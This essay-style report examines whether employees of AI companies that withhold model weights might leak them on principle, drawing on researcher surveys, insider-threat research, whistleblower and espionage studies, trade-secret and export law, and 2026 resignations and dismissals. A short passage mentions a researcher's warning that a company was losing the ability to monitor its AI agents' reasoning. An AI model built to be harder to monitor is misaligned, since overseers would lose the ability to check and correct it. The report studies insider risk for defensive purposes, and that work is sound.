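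Control of AI by a few dominant actors was the subject of 3.9% of answers, and unequal distribution of AI's benefits and harms was the subject of 3.8%, or roughly 140 people each. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%. Only 0.2% mentioned international competition or conflict, but the survey took place two years before the US order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models.

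These figures are a reason to doubt that much of the field is preoccupied with the power or fairness arguments for openness, but they don't measure how many people accept those arguments. Respondents could name only one worry, and someone who wrote about unemployment might be almost as worried about monopoly. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

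Most respondents also agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". This is the more troubling result for a company that withholds its models, because the question was specifically about advanced models and respondents answered it after ChatGPT's release. But the UCL team deliberately left "open-source" undefined, so some respondents may have had published code or free access in mind, rather than weights that anyone can download. It is also much easier to agree that models should be open than to say that researchers must share a model every time. So the two surveys are compatible, since a majority may favor open models in general while a minority regards releasing them as a duty.

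Other answers suggest how that majority might divide over a dangerous model. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, which is a reason for creators to be careful about releasing them. But respondents working in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. An employee who thinks the risks are exaggerated has less reason to accept them as grounds for secrecy.

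The respondents may be unusual, because only about 4% of those invited ended up in the analysis, and people with strong opinions about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and the rest worked in industry or government. The published results have no separate figures for employees of companies that withhold their strongest models.

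Surveys of experts on good practice don't measure how many of an AI company's engineers would rather publish the weights. GovAI's *New Survey*, for example, asked a group of experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should do. Broad agreement among such experts is useful for deciding which safeguards a company should adopt.

### Favoring openness without wanting to impose it

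Scientists generally strongly support openness in principle, but many dislike being forced into it. *The State of Open Data 2025* surveyed more than 4,700 researchers in 151 countries, and 81% supported open data. But Times Higher Education's *Open data mandates losing support among researchers* reports that in 2025 only 30% of US researchers supported a national mandate to share research data, down from 53% a decade earlier. In Australia, support fell from 63% to 27%.

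These researchers may have lost patience with paperwork rather than with sharing, and few of them work on AI. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that everyone who favors openness would override a colleague's decision to keep something private. A mandate at least comes from a public body, applies to everyone and gives notice, whereas a leaker imposes openness on hundreds of colleagues without their consent.

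### Who chooses to work at a closed company

These surveys all describe researchers in general, but a leaker has to be someone who works with a withheld model. People choose their employers partly by how much they can publish, and the economist Scott Stern found a way to put a price on that choice in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers at once. He compared the offers that each scientist received, because comparing pay between scientists would have been misleading if the ablest got both higher salaries and more freedom.

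Firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average than firms that didn't. A hypothetical biologist offered $100,000 by a secretive firm could expect about $75,000 from one that allowed publishing. The discount appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person, but it remained when he excluded university jobs.

An average doesn't show how widely people differ. *The Price of Silence*, a study of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others wanted a great deal. Scientists who published mainly to improve their job prospects wanted less than those who published to advance knowledge. Those with more ability and better training wanted more.

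If machine learning researchers are similar, closed companies will tend to attract people who don't mind secrecy, while those who believe in sharing knowledge for its own sake tend to go elsewhere. Some people also join because they agree with withholding dangerous models. Both effects should make the belief that would motivate a principled leak less common inside these companies than outside.

Researchers who value openness may still join a secretive AI company, however, either for the money, since leading companies can easily afford to pay a third more, or to work on the best models. Both studies are also about biologists and about publishing one's own research, which a company can allow while keeping its weights private. A researcher whose papers come out on time may never have to decide whether she objects to keeping the weights private.

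A company can also become more secretive after people have joined it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The text reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, the 2017 Google work that today's language models are based on.

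Some of the reported decisions went beyond protecting inventions. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to unnamed insiders, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If these accounts are accurate, the company broke the part of the openness norm that researchers hold most strongly, even though some of its staff had joined when it was famous for publishing. Withholding an unflattering result is harder to justify on safety grounds than withholding a dangerous model.

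Researchers who resent such rules can leave, as Carlini did. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, which evidently did not stop these people from taking jobs there. Another 21% went to Meta, which has published many of its models. Zeki's researchers think the publishing rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, but the departures only coincided with the rules, and pay or better prospects could explain them.

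A simple calculation shows how much difference selection could make. Let p be the share of all researchers who hold the belief, and s their chance of working at a closed company relative to everyone else's. The share of believers inside closed companies is then

ps / (ps + 1 − p).

If 22% of machine learning researchers believe in openness, as Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests, and believers are half as likely as others to work at a closed company, they make up about 12% of its researchers. If they are a quarter as likely, they make up about 7%. These relative likelihoods are guesses, and the 22% comes from a question about ordinary research in 2019, so the true share could be well outside this range. Even 7% of a research staff of 1,000 would be 70 people. A large AI company therefore probably employs dozens of people who think it should publish its weights, unless believers are far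 less likely to work there than assumed here or most of them make an exception for the most powerful models.

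## What turns disagreement into a leak, and what deters it

A large AI company probably employs dozens of people who think it should publish its model weights, but almost none of them will ever leak the weights. To do so, an employee would have to come to believe that he must fix the policy himself, and accept that he will betray his colleagues and break the law.

There are too few known cases of principled weight leaks to study directly. Researchers have studied spies, saboteurs, employees who reported wrongdoing and officials who gave documents to the press. Each group resembles principled leakers in some ways, but none is a close match.

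### The critical path

A common explanation of how employees turn against their employers is the "critical path". *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes it as four elements that tend to build up in order. The person starts with predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules or contacts hostile to the organization. They then face stressors, such as a bereavement, debts or a bad performance review. Next, they begin to worry colleagues, perhaps by quarreling, missing work or ignoring security procedures. Finally, the employer responds badly, by overlooking these signs or by acting so harshly that the employee becomes angrier.

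One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave a huge store of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had a history of psychological problems and long-standing ties to hackers. The Army reprimanded her for posting a video of a secure room on YouTube, and she later reacted violently to counseling about her performance. The Army demoted her, planned to discharge her and took away her weapon, but left her with access to classified systems.

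The percentages behind the model describe only people who went on to offend. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave information to a foreign government, and 80% of offenders had already come to their employer's attention for troubling behavior. Plenty of loyal employees also get a poor review or argue with a manager, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how much these events raise the risk.

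Even a good set of warning signs would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 people can copy a model, that one of them will leak it, and that a screening method catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people, and any flagged person would have less than a 1% chance of being the leaker. Shaw and Sellers accept that nobody has established how well such methods predict harmful acts. They recommend their own method for assessing employees who have already caused concern.

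The model fits a principled leaker less well than it fits a spy or saboteur. Shaw and Sellers claim that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts, so their model does not easily account for a conscientious engineer with a clean record. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, similarly explains both spying and leaking by personality problems, a personal crisis and an opportunity, but she distinguishes self-serving spies from heroic ones and discusses only the self-serving. Shaw and Sellers' warning signs also include travel to, or immigration from, places associated with an adversary. Using these signs at an AI company would put many foreign researchers under suspicion and give them a new reason to think the company unfair.

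The most useful part of the model for an AI company is its account of the employer's response. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. They also cite a finding that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of acts of sabotage against critical computer systems. A company that punishes a researcher for arguing in favor of open weights could therefore make an enemy of her. If it dismisses her, it needs to cut off her access first.

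### Fairness against loyalty

Reporting a colleague can be fair to the victims but disloyal to the colleague. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies, with participants recruited online, that tested whether the weight people give to these two values affects what they do.

They first asked 83 people how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative for each of seven offenses, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so the difference in values accounted for only about 8% of the variation in answers.

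To test whether the values caused the difference, Waytz and colleagues asked 142 other people to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. Average willingness to report, on a seven-point scale, was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. When they repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essays and the questions as separate studies to make the purpose harder to guess, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30. In both experiments, the essays affected people's willingness to report friends and relatives but made almost no difference to their willingness to report strangers.

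The other two studies concerned real decisions. In one, 61 people described a time they had reported someone, and 44 of them gave reasons that independent readers classed as fairness. Of 74 people who had kept quiet, only four gave fairness as a reason, while 36 gave loyalty. In the other study, 157 people wrote essays and then saw a sloppy piece of work, supposedly by another online worker. Those who had written about fairness were more willing than the rest to report the worker and recommend a ban, scoring 4.36 against 3.72.

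These results apply only partly to leaks. Waytz and colleagues defined whistleblowing as reporting unethical behavior to a third party, such as someone in authority. A person who reports a thief lets the authority decide what to do, but a leaker decides himself. The company may also have done nothing wrong, since it can normally keep its own product private.

Fairness could also count against a leak. An engineer may think it unfair to deny foreigners access to a model, but equally unfair to expose hospitals to attackers or give away the work of hundreds of colleagues. This conflict didn't arise in the experiments, because theft and cheating are plainly unfair. The participants also risked nothing. In a newspaper article about their research, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

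The findings on loyalty probably transfer better. A leaker betrays people he works with every day, whose jobs and shares may lose value. If loyalty matters most in close relationships, a close-knit team gives a company some protection, which weakens when an engineer's friends leave or managers break up his team. But loyalty can also motivate a leak. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) describe whistleblowers as torn between loyalty to a colleague and loyalty to those who would benefit, such as society at large. An openness advocate may feel more loyal to science, or to the country he grew up in, than to his employer.

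### Famous whistleblowers and ordinary ones

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people who had actually come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each, they used interviews, news reports and academic sources to record 58 details about the person, the organization and what happened.

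The typical whistleblower was about 45, well educated and doing well in a large organization. At least 90% worked for the organization they exposed, and about 80% of these were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% had a moral motive, though at least a third also had a grudge. They resemble the conscientious engineer more than the troubled employee described by the critical path.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organization, and half first went outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the information. This fits the idea that people turn to outsiders after losing faith in internal channels, although half of the whistleblowers didn't try those channels first.

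The sample can't show how often insiders act, because Beri and Baker didn't count the people who knew about similar wrongdoing and kept quiet. They also drew their cases at random from lists that a case has to be well known to get onto, so the sample represents those lists but not whistleblowers in general. They acknowledge both problems and suspect that fame helps explain why only four of the 30 sought anonymity.

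Famous cases can be misleading, as a survey of US federal employees shows. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzed responses from 42,020 people, 3,770 of whom had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these witnesses, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act on it, 1,312 did not report it at all, and most of the rest told only friends, relatives or coworkers. Only 359 of the 1,764 went to outsiders such as the police, Congress, a union or the press, and 272 of the 359 also reported internally.

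So at most 20% of the civil servants who reported wrongdoing went outside first, compared with half of the famous whistleblowers. Dungan and colleagues also found support for the experiments on fairness and loyalty. People who cared more about the wider public were more likely to have reported, and those who worried about seeming disloyal were less likely. But the survey doesn't measure how often people leak either, since most of the wrongdoing was waste of public money and reporting it was lawful.

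### What American spies wanted

Spies do break the law, at great personal risk. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) classifies the strongest motive of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. The table groups these people by when their offenses began.

| Strongest motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
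| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| All offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Money was the strongest motive for almost half of them, and a grievance was the strongest for about one in eight. Ideology comes under "divided loyalties", which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States. The category combines committed communists with people who only wanted to help another country, so the 52 cases are an upper limit on the number who acted mainly for an idea. Divided loyalty was the sole motive in only 20 of the 52.

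Taylor and Snow, in an older study of American spies that treated ideology as a separate motive, thought it was becoming less important. Herbig's figures suggest the opposite, with divided loyalties rising from 18% of offenders who began in the 1980s to 35% of those who began later. Part of the increase may come from her wider definition of espionage, which includes leaks and export violations, and part from the growing number of people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. AI companies also employ many such people, but that does not mean those employees are likely to leak. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason.

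Only seven of the 209 were leakers. One was Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI contractor who in 2009 gave a blogger about 200 pages of transcripts from wiretaps at the Israeli embassy. He was uneasy about Israel's lobbying and feared an Israeli attack on Iran. He later told the judge that idealism and misguided patriotism had led him to a bad decision. His motive was much like that of someone who leaks weights on principle, except that he wanted to expose what a government was doing rather than distribute a tool.

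### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Legitimacy is the belief, among people bound by a rule, that its makers had the right to make it and made it fairly. An employee who sees a decision to withhold a model as legitimate can obey it even if they think it is mistaken.

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who thought the authorities were legitimate reported obeying everyday laws more often, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on being treated fairly by them than on getting the result they wanted.

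Jerald Greenberg found a similar pattern in a 1990 study of a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while managers at the other said little. Employee theft rose at both plants, but more where managers said little. In the federal survey, Dungan and colleagues found that a whistleblower's odds of using only internal channels rose by about 17% for each point on a five-point scale of how fair the organization seemed. Some whistleblowers, though, may have decided that their agency was unfair only after it ignored them.

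Suppose that two companies withhold the same model. One has published the tests a model must pass before release, who decides, and when they will review the decision. The other says only that the model is too dangerous. Research on fairness predicts that an employee who favors release is more likely to accept the decision at the first company, where she can check whether managers followed their own rules, point out a mistake and wait for the next review. At the second company, she has to guess the reason and may well suspect profit or politics. Anthropic made much the same complaint about the government order of June 2026.

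Published criteria can also backfire. If a model passes every test and the company still withholds it, employees will have good reason to think that safety was never the real concern.

Fair procedures probably have the least effect on the people most likely to leak. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after federal agents seized Elián González, a Cuban boy, from relatives in Miami in 2000 to return him to his father. People with strong moral convictions about the case judged the seizure mostly by whether they agreed with the result, and their earlier views on whether the process was fair mattered little. Fair procedures may therefore do more to keep mild disagreement from growing than to restrain someone who already sees withholding model weights as a serious wrong.

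### Trade secrets and export controls

The weights of a withheld model are almost certainly a trade secret under US law, because they are valuable, other people don't have them and the company takes steps to protect them. Section 1832 of Title 18 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to take a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner. Section 1831 covers theft that the person intends or knows will benefit a foreign government or its agents, with a maximum of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Both sections apply to attempts, so an engineer caught halfway through copying the files may still go to prison.

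Giving the weights away would probably not be a defense. A leaker could argue that he wanted no economic benefit for anyone, but people who could now run an expensive model without paying its developer would gain. Prosecutors might also try to use section 1831, since anyone who publishes weights worldwide knows that foreign governments can download them, but that case would be harder to win if the leaker had no dealings with any government.

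Section 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, gives narrow immunity to people who disclose trade secrets. They may disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or include it in a court filing under seal. Publishing a model's weights meets none of these conditions. Withholding a model isn't normally illegal, so there is usually no violation to report. An engineer who thinks the company lied to a regulator about a model could use the immunity to hand over evidence in confidence.

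Export law is less settled. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The June 2026 order restricted two named models, and the government lifted it within three weeks. Whether a leaker breaks export law may therefore depend on which model they leak and when. A willful violation of US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison.

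Actual sentences are usually well below the maximum. Herbig found that 42% of offenders who began after 1990 received between one and five years, and Leibowitz got 20 months. A weight leaker might get a longer sentence, since federal guidelines tie the recommended sentence for theft largely to the financial loss, and a leading model is very expensive to train.

### Money and the chance of getting caught

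AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years. Anyone who leaves or loses the job usually forfeits the unvested shares. Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell, because employees often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale or go public.

An engineer might have $4 million in unvested shares and $6 million in vested shares that she hasn't been able to sell (the figures are invented). If she leaked the weights, she would lose the $4 million as soon as the company fired her. The company could also take back the vested shares if her contract allowed it, and in any case it could sue her for far more than they are worth. An employee on a work visa could also lose the right to stay in the country.

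Shares also make resigning expensive. The same engineer would forfeit $4 million by leaving in protest, so she might stay, grow more resentful and keep her access to the weights. Shares are less likely to deter leaks by contractors, who may have none, and by early employees who have already sold enough to be rich.

Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A weight leaker would have reason to worry about getting caught. Herbig describes a 2009 leak to Fox News from a secret report on North Korea that only 95 analysts were authorized to see. Investigators compared one analyst's badge records, phone calls and emails with the reporter's, and reconstructed months of contact between them. A company that logs everyone who opens its weights would also begin with a short list of suspects. Seeking anonymity may not protect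 a leaker either, since two of the four whistleblowers who sought it in Beri and Baker's sample were identified.

Most leakers of government information have faced much better odds. Herbig reports that between 2005 and 2009, US agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which identified 14 suspects and indicted none. But leaking weights means moving a very large set of files, whereas an official can leak a secret in a conversation.

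### Whether punishment deters the committed

Some people doubt that any of these penalties would stop a committed leaker, because someone who thinks he is preventing tyranny may accept prison. Dungan and colleagues' survey partly supports this view. Employees who feared reprisal said they were less willing to report wrongdoing, but fear did not predict whether employees who had seen wrongdoing reported it. At least 13 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied feared retaliation and came forward anyway. Herbig counted 24 offenders who acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment.

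Other results in the same studies suggest that the threat of punishment does deter people. Federal employees who attached more importance to anonymity and protection from reprisal were less likely to have reported what they saw. Reporting is also lawful, so people who would risk a promotion to report might not risk ten years in prison to leak. Many leakers try hard to avoid punishment. For example, the North Korea analyst and the reporter used code names in their emails. Lists of leakers and whistleblowers also leave out everyone whom the threat of punishment stopped, which makes deterrence look weaker than it is.

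A simple model helps to explain which deterrents might work on a committed person. Let V be the value he places on the public having the weights and L the loss he would suffer if caught, both on the same scale. Let s be the chance that the leak succeeds and p the chance that he gets caught. He goes ahead if

sV > pL.

Someone with a very high V may accept even a long prison sentence. But he still wants the leak to succeed, so making the weights harder to copy (lowering s) should discourage him too. V will be lower if he expects a comparable open-weight model within a few months. Punishment probably deters most people who merely disagree with withholding weights, but a company should not rely on it to stop someone who has already decided to leak.

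### When monitoring causes resentment

Watching staff more closely can raise a company's chance of catching a leaker, but it may also give staff a new grievance. In *Stripped of Agency*, Chase Thiel and colleagues gave American workers tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told some of them that they were under surveillance. Those workers cheated more than the others, apparently because they felt less responsible for their behavior. The effect was weaker among those who felt fairly treated.

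Cheating on a small task is very different from publishing a company's most valuable files, so the experiment is weak evidence that monitoring causes leaks. But it does suggest that the kind of monitoring matters. An alert whenever anyone copies the weights applies equally to the chief scientist and a new contractor, and its purpose is obvious. Searching employees' messages for support for open models would target an opinion that is common among AI researchers. Employees who held it would learn to keep quiet, and managers would be less likely to hear their objections in time to answer them.

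## Leaving, speaking out and staff turnover

An employee who thinks a company is wrong to withhold its models can leave, or can stay and try to change the policy. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm or organization they depend on gets worse. He argued that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, but that if leaving is very easy, those who care most go first and nobody stays to argue. In his account, loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them time to speak up.

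Leaving and speaking out are both lawful, and an openness advocate who is content with either has no reason to leak. But leaving doesn't release her old employer's weights, so it advances her cause mainly if she can promote openness elsewhere.

### Employers that publish weights

In 2026 an openness advocate could choose among several well-funded employers. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. It published its first model with full weights in July 2026 so that people could "make it their own", according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). The company has about 200 staff and plans to make its money from a service for customizing models, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*.

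Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reports that the company announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. A week later it had not released the model. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* reports that Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025 and will help South Korea develop its own AI under a deal that the US government brokered. An engineer who thinks closed models are unfair to other countries could therefore take a paid job working on that problem.

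Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models. The French company Mistral has published many of its models and kept others closed. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has gone further than most by publishing training data and code along with its weights. Meta is a less certain choice than it used to be. It turned to proprietary models after its open Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines launches an open-weight AI model* (2026). But in August 2026 it launched an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times.

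People have moved from closed companies to open ones, but it is hard to show that openness was their reason. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Reflection's chief executive as saying that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". This is also a sales pitch to businesses, and it doesn't explain why the founders left DeepMind. John Schulman and Lilian Weng, two senior figures in OpenAI's safety work, left in 2024 and later joined Thinking Machines, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. They joined more than a year before it published a model, and Schulman first spent several months at Anthropic. Two Thinking Machines co-founders moved in the opposite direction, to OpenAI, in January 2026. Carlini's move from DeepMind to Anthropic is still the clearest case of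 a researcher leaving over openness, but his concern was publishing papers.

For someone who mainly wants the public to have good models, changing jobs usually achieves more than leaking. A leak releases one model, which open-weight developers would match in about four months on average if Epoch AI's estimate holds. A researcher at an open-weight company can contribute to every model it publishes without risking prison, but she will work on weaker models. Thinking Machines, for example, admits that its open-weight model Inkling is not the strongest available, even among open models.

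Changing jobs doesn't help an advocate who wants the public to have one particular model, or an ability that open-weight companies also refuse to release. Some employees also can't move quickly because they have signed agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, doesn't enforce these agreements, but Britain enforces some. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some of its British staff from working for rivals for up to a year.

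### Arguing from inside

Openness has been a legitimate subject of argument at OpenAI, at least. In January 2025 Sam Altman told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and that not all his colleagues agreed. That August OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Competition from DeepSeek may have influenced this more than anything staff said. But an advocate at OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the policy can change. She could also point out to her managers that the company signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights, as Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported.

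The largest recent efforts by staff to influence AI companies have been about the dangers of AI rather than openness. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. The signatories included people at Thinking Machines and Mistral, so some staff at companies that publish weights evidently want the field to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. Employees run little risk by agreeing with their chief executive, so the petition is weak evidence that staff can safely oppose their own company.

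A better test is the letter in which more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse any Pentagon contract that would use the company's AI for classified work, according to IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*. These employees were challenging a business decision, as an openness advocate would. But their request was easier to justify to colleagues than an openness advocate's would be, because they were asking Google to turn down contracts rather than give away its most valuable product.

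Staff have also begun to organize across companies. A New York Times report in The Irish Times, based on conversations with a dozen employees, describes workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing AI's risks in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. In September 2026, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants "stronger safeguards" and aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She told people considering resigning to also ask "how to use your leverage in staying", which is very close to Hirschman's point about voice.

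Collective pressure has worked before. In 2024 OpenAI was telling departing employees that they would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and believed he was giving up millions of dollars. William Saunders, who had signed, told TIME that he might lose access to shares worth millions by giving the interview. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back the shares of people who criticized it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter demanding a "right to warn" regulators, boards and the public about risks.

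Not all their colleagues approved. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, called the letter "a massive crack" in the trust that safety work needs, because people have to know that others will keep their confidences. An openness advocate would probably face a harsher version of this objection, since she wants to give away what her colleagues are trying to protect. She would also have fewer natural allies, because cautious colleagues would think her reckless and commercially minded ones would think her bad for business.

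### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. He announced his departure on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI that improves itself, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He forfeited all his Anthropic shares because none would vest until he had been there six months, but he kept his OpenAI shares.

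Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would have to cut corners later, and thought that "excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead, a case he could make without confidential documents.

After Coxon resigned, staff at several companies quickly urged their executives to pause development, and members of Congress called for investigations. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. It's difficult to say how much of this Coxon caused, because the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many of the same people in July. But Coxon, a researcher with no official position, did get worldwide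 attention by resigning lawfully.

An openness advocate could try the same thing but should expect a smaller audience. Reporters and politicians would be more interested in an insider who says AI may kill everyone than in one who says a company should publish its model, particularly when Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies have already signed a letter in favor of open weights.

Coxon described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "eventually it kind of snapped". If disagreement over openness grows the same way, an employer may have months in which an unhappy researcher is still talking to colleagues. The researcher's choice at the breaking point depends largely on whether resigning seems worthwhile. Coxon wanted to stop contributing to the race and to warn people about it, and resigning let him do both.

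### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models act as people intend. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another safety organization. OpenAI let the investigators work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

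OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it was close to signing contracts with outside safety assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

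The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the company had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

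Wang said the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive. It also says the three were not the source of a story in The Information, a technology news site, about new OpenAI designs that would be harder to monitor.

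Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three researchers have an interest in defending themselves. The accounts are also compatible, since employees can be both careless with information and sincere in their criticism, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

Other staff who accept OpenAI's account will probably take more care with confidential material, which makes leaks less likely, but those who believe the researchers may conclude that honest discussion with approved outsiders can get them fired. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". A company in this position would do well to give its staff specific reasons for a dismissal, as far as privacy allows, because vague ones leave them guessing.

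Coxon, the dismissed researchers and the staff coalition all wanted more caution. None of them asked for the release of a withheld model, and most would presumably be appalled by a leak. Their experience is useful evidence of how companies treat dissent, but weak evidence of what openness advocates would do. The dismissed researchers came closest to advocating openness, because they wanted an "open and transparent culture of dialogue" with outside experts. But like Carlini, they wanted openness about safety findings rather than weights.

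### What whistleblower rules protect

Whistleblower laws protect employees from retaliation when they report certain things to certain people. Three sets of rules deal specifically with AI companies. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes the proposed federal act in the last row of the table.

| Rule | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act |
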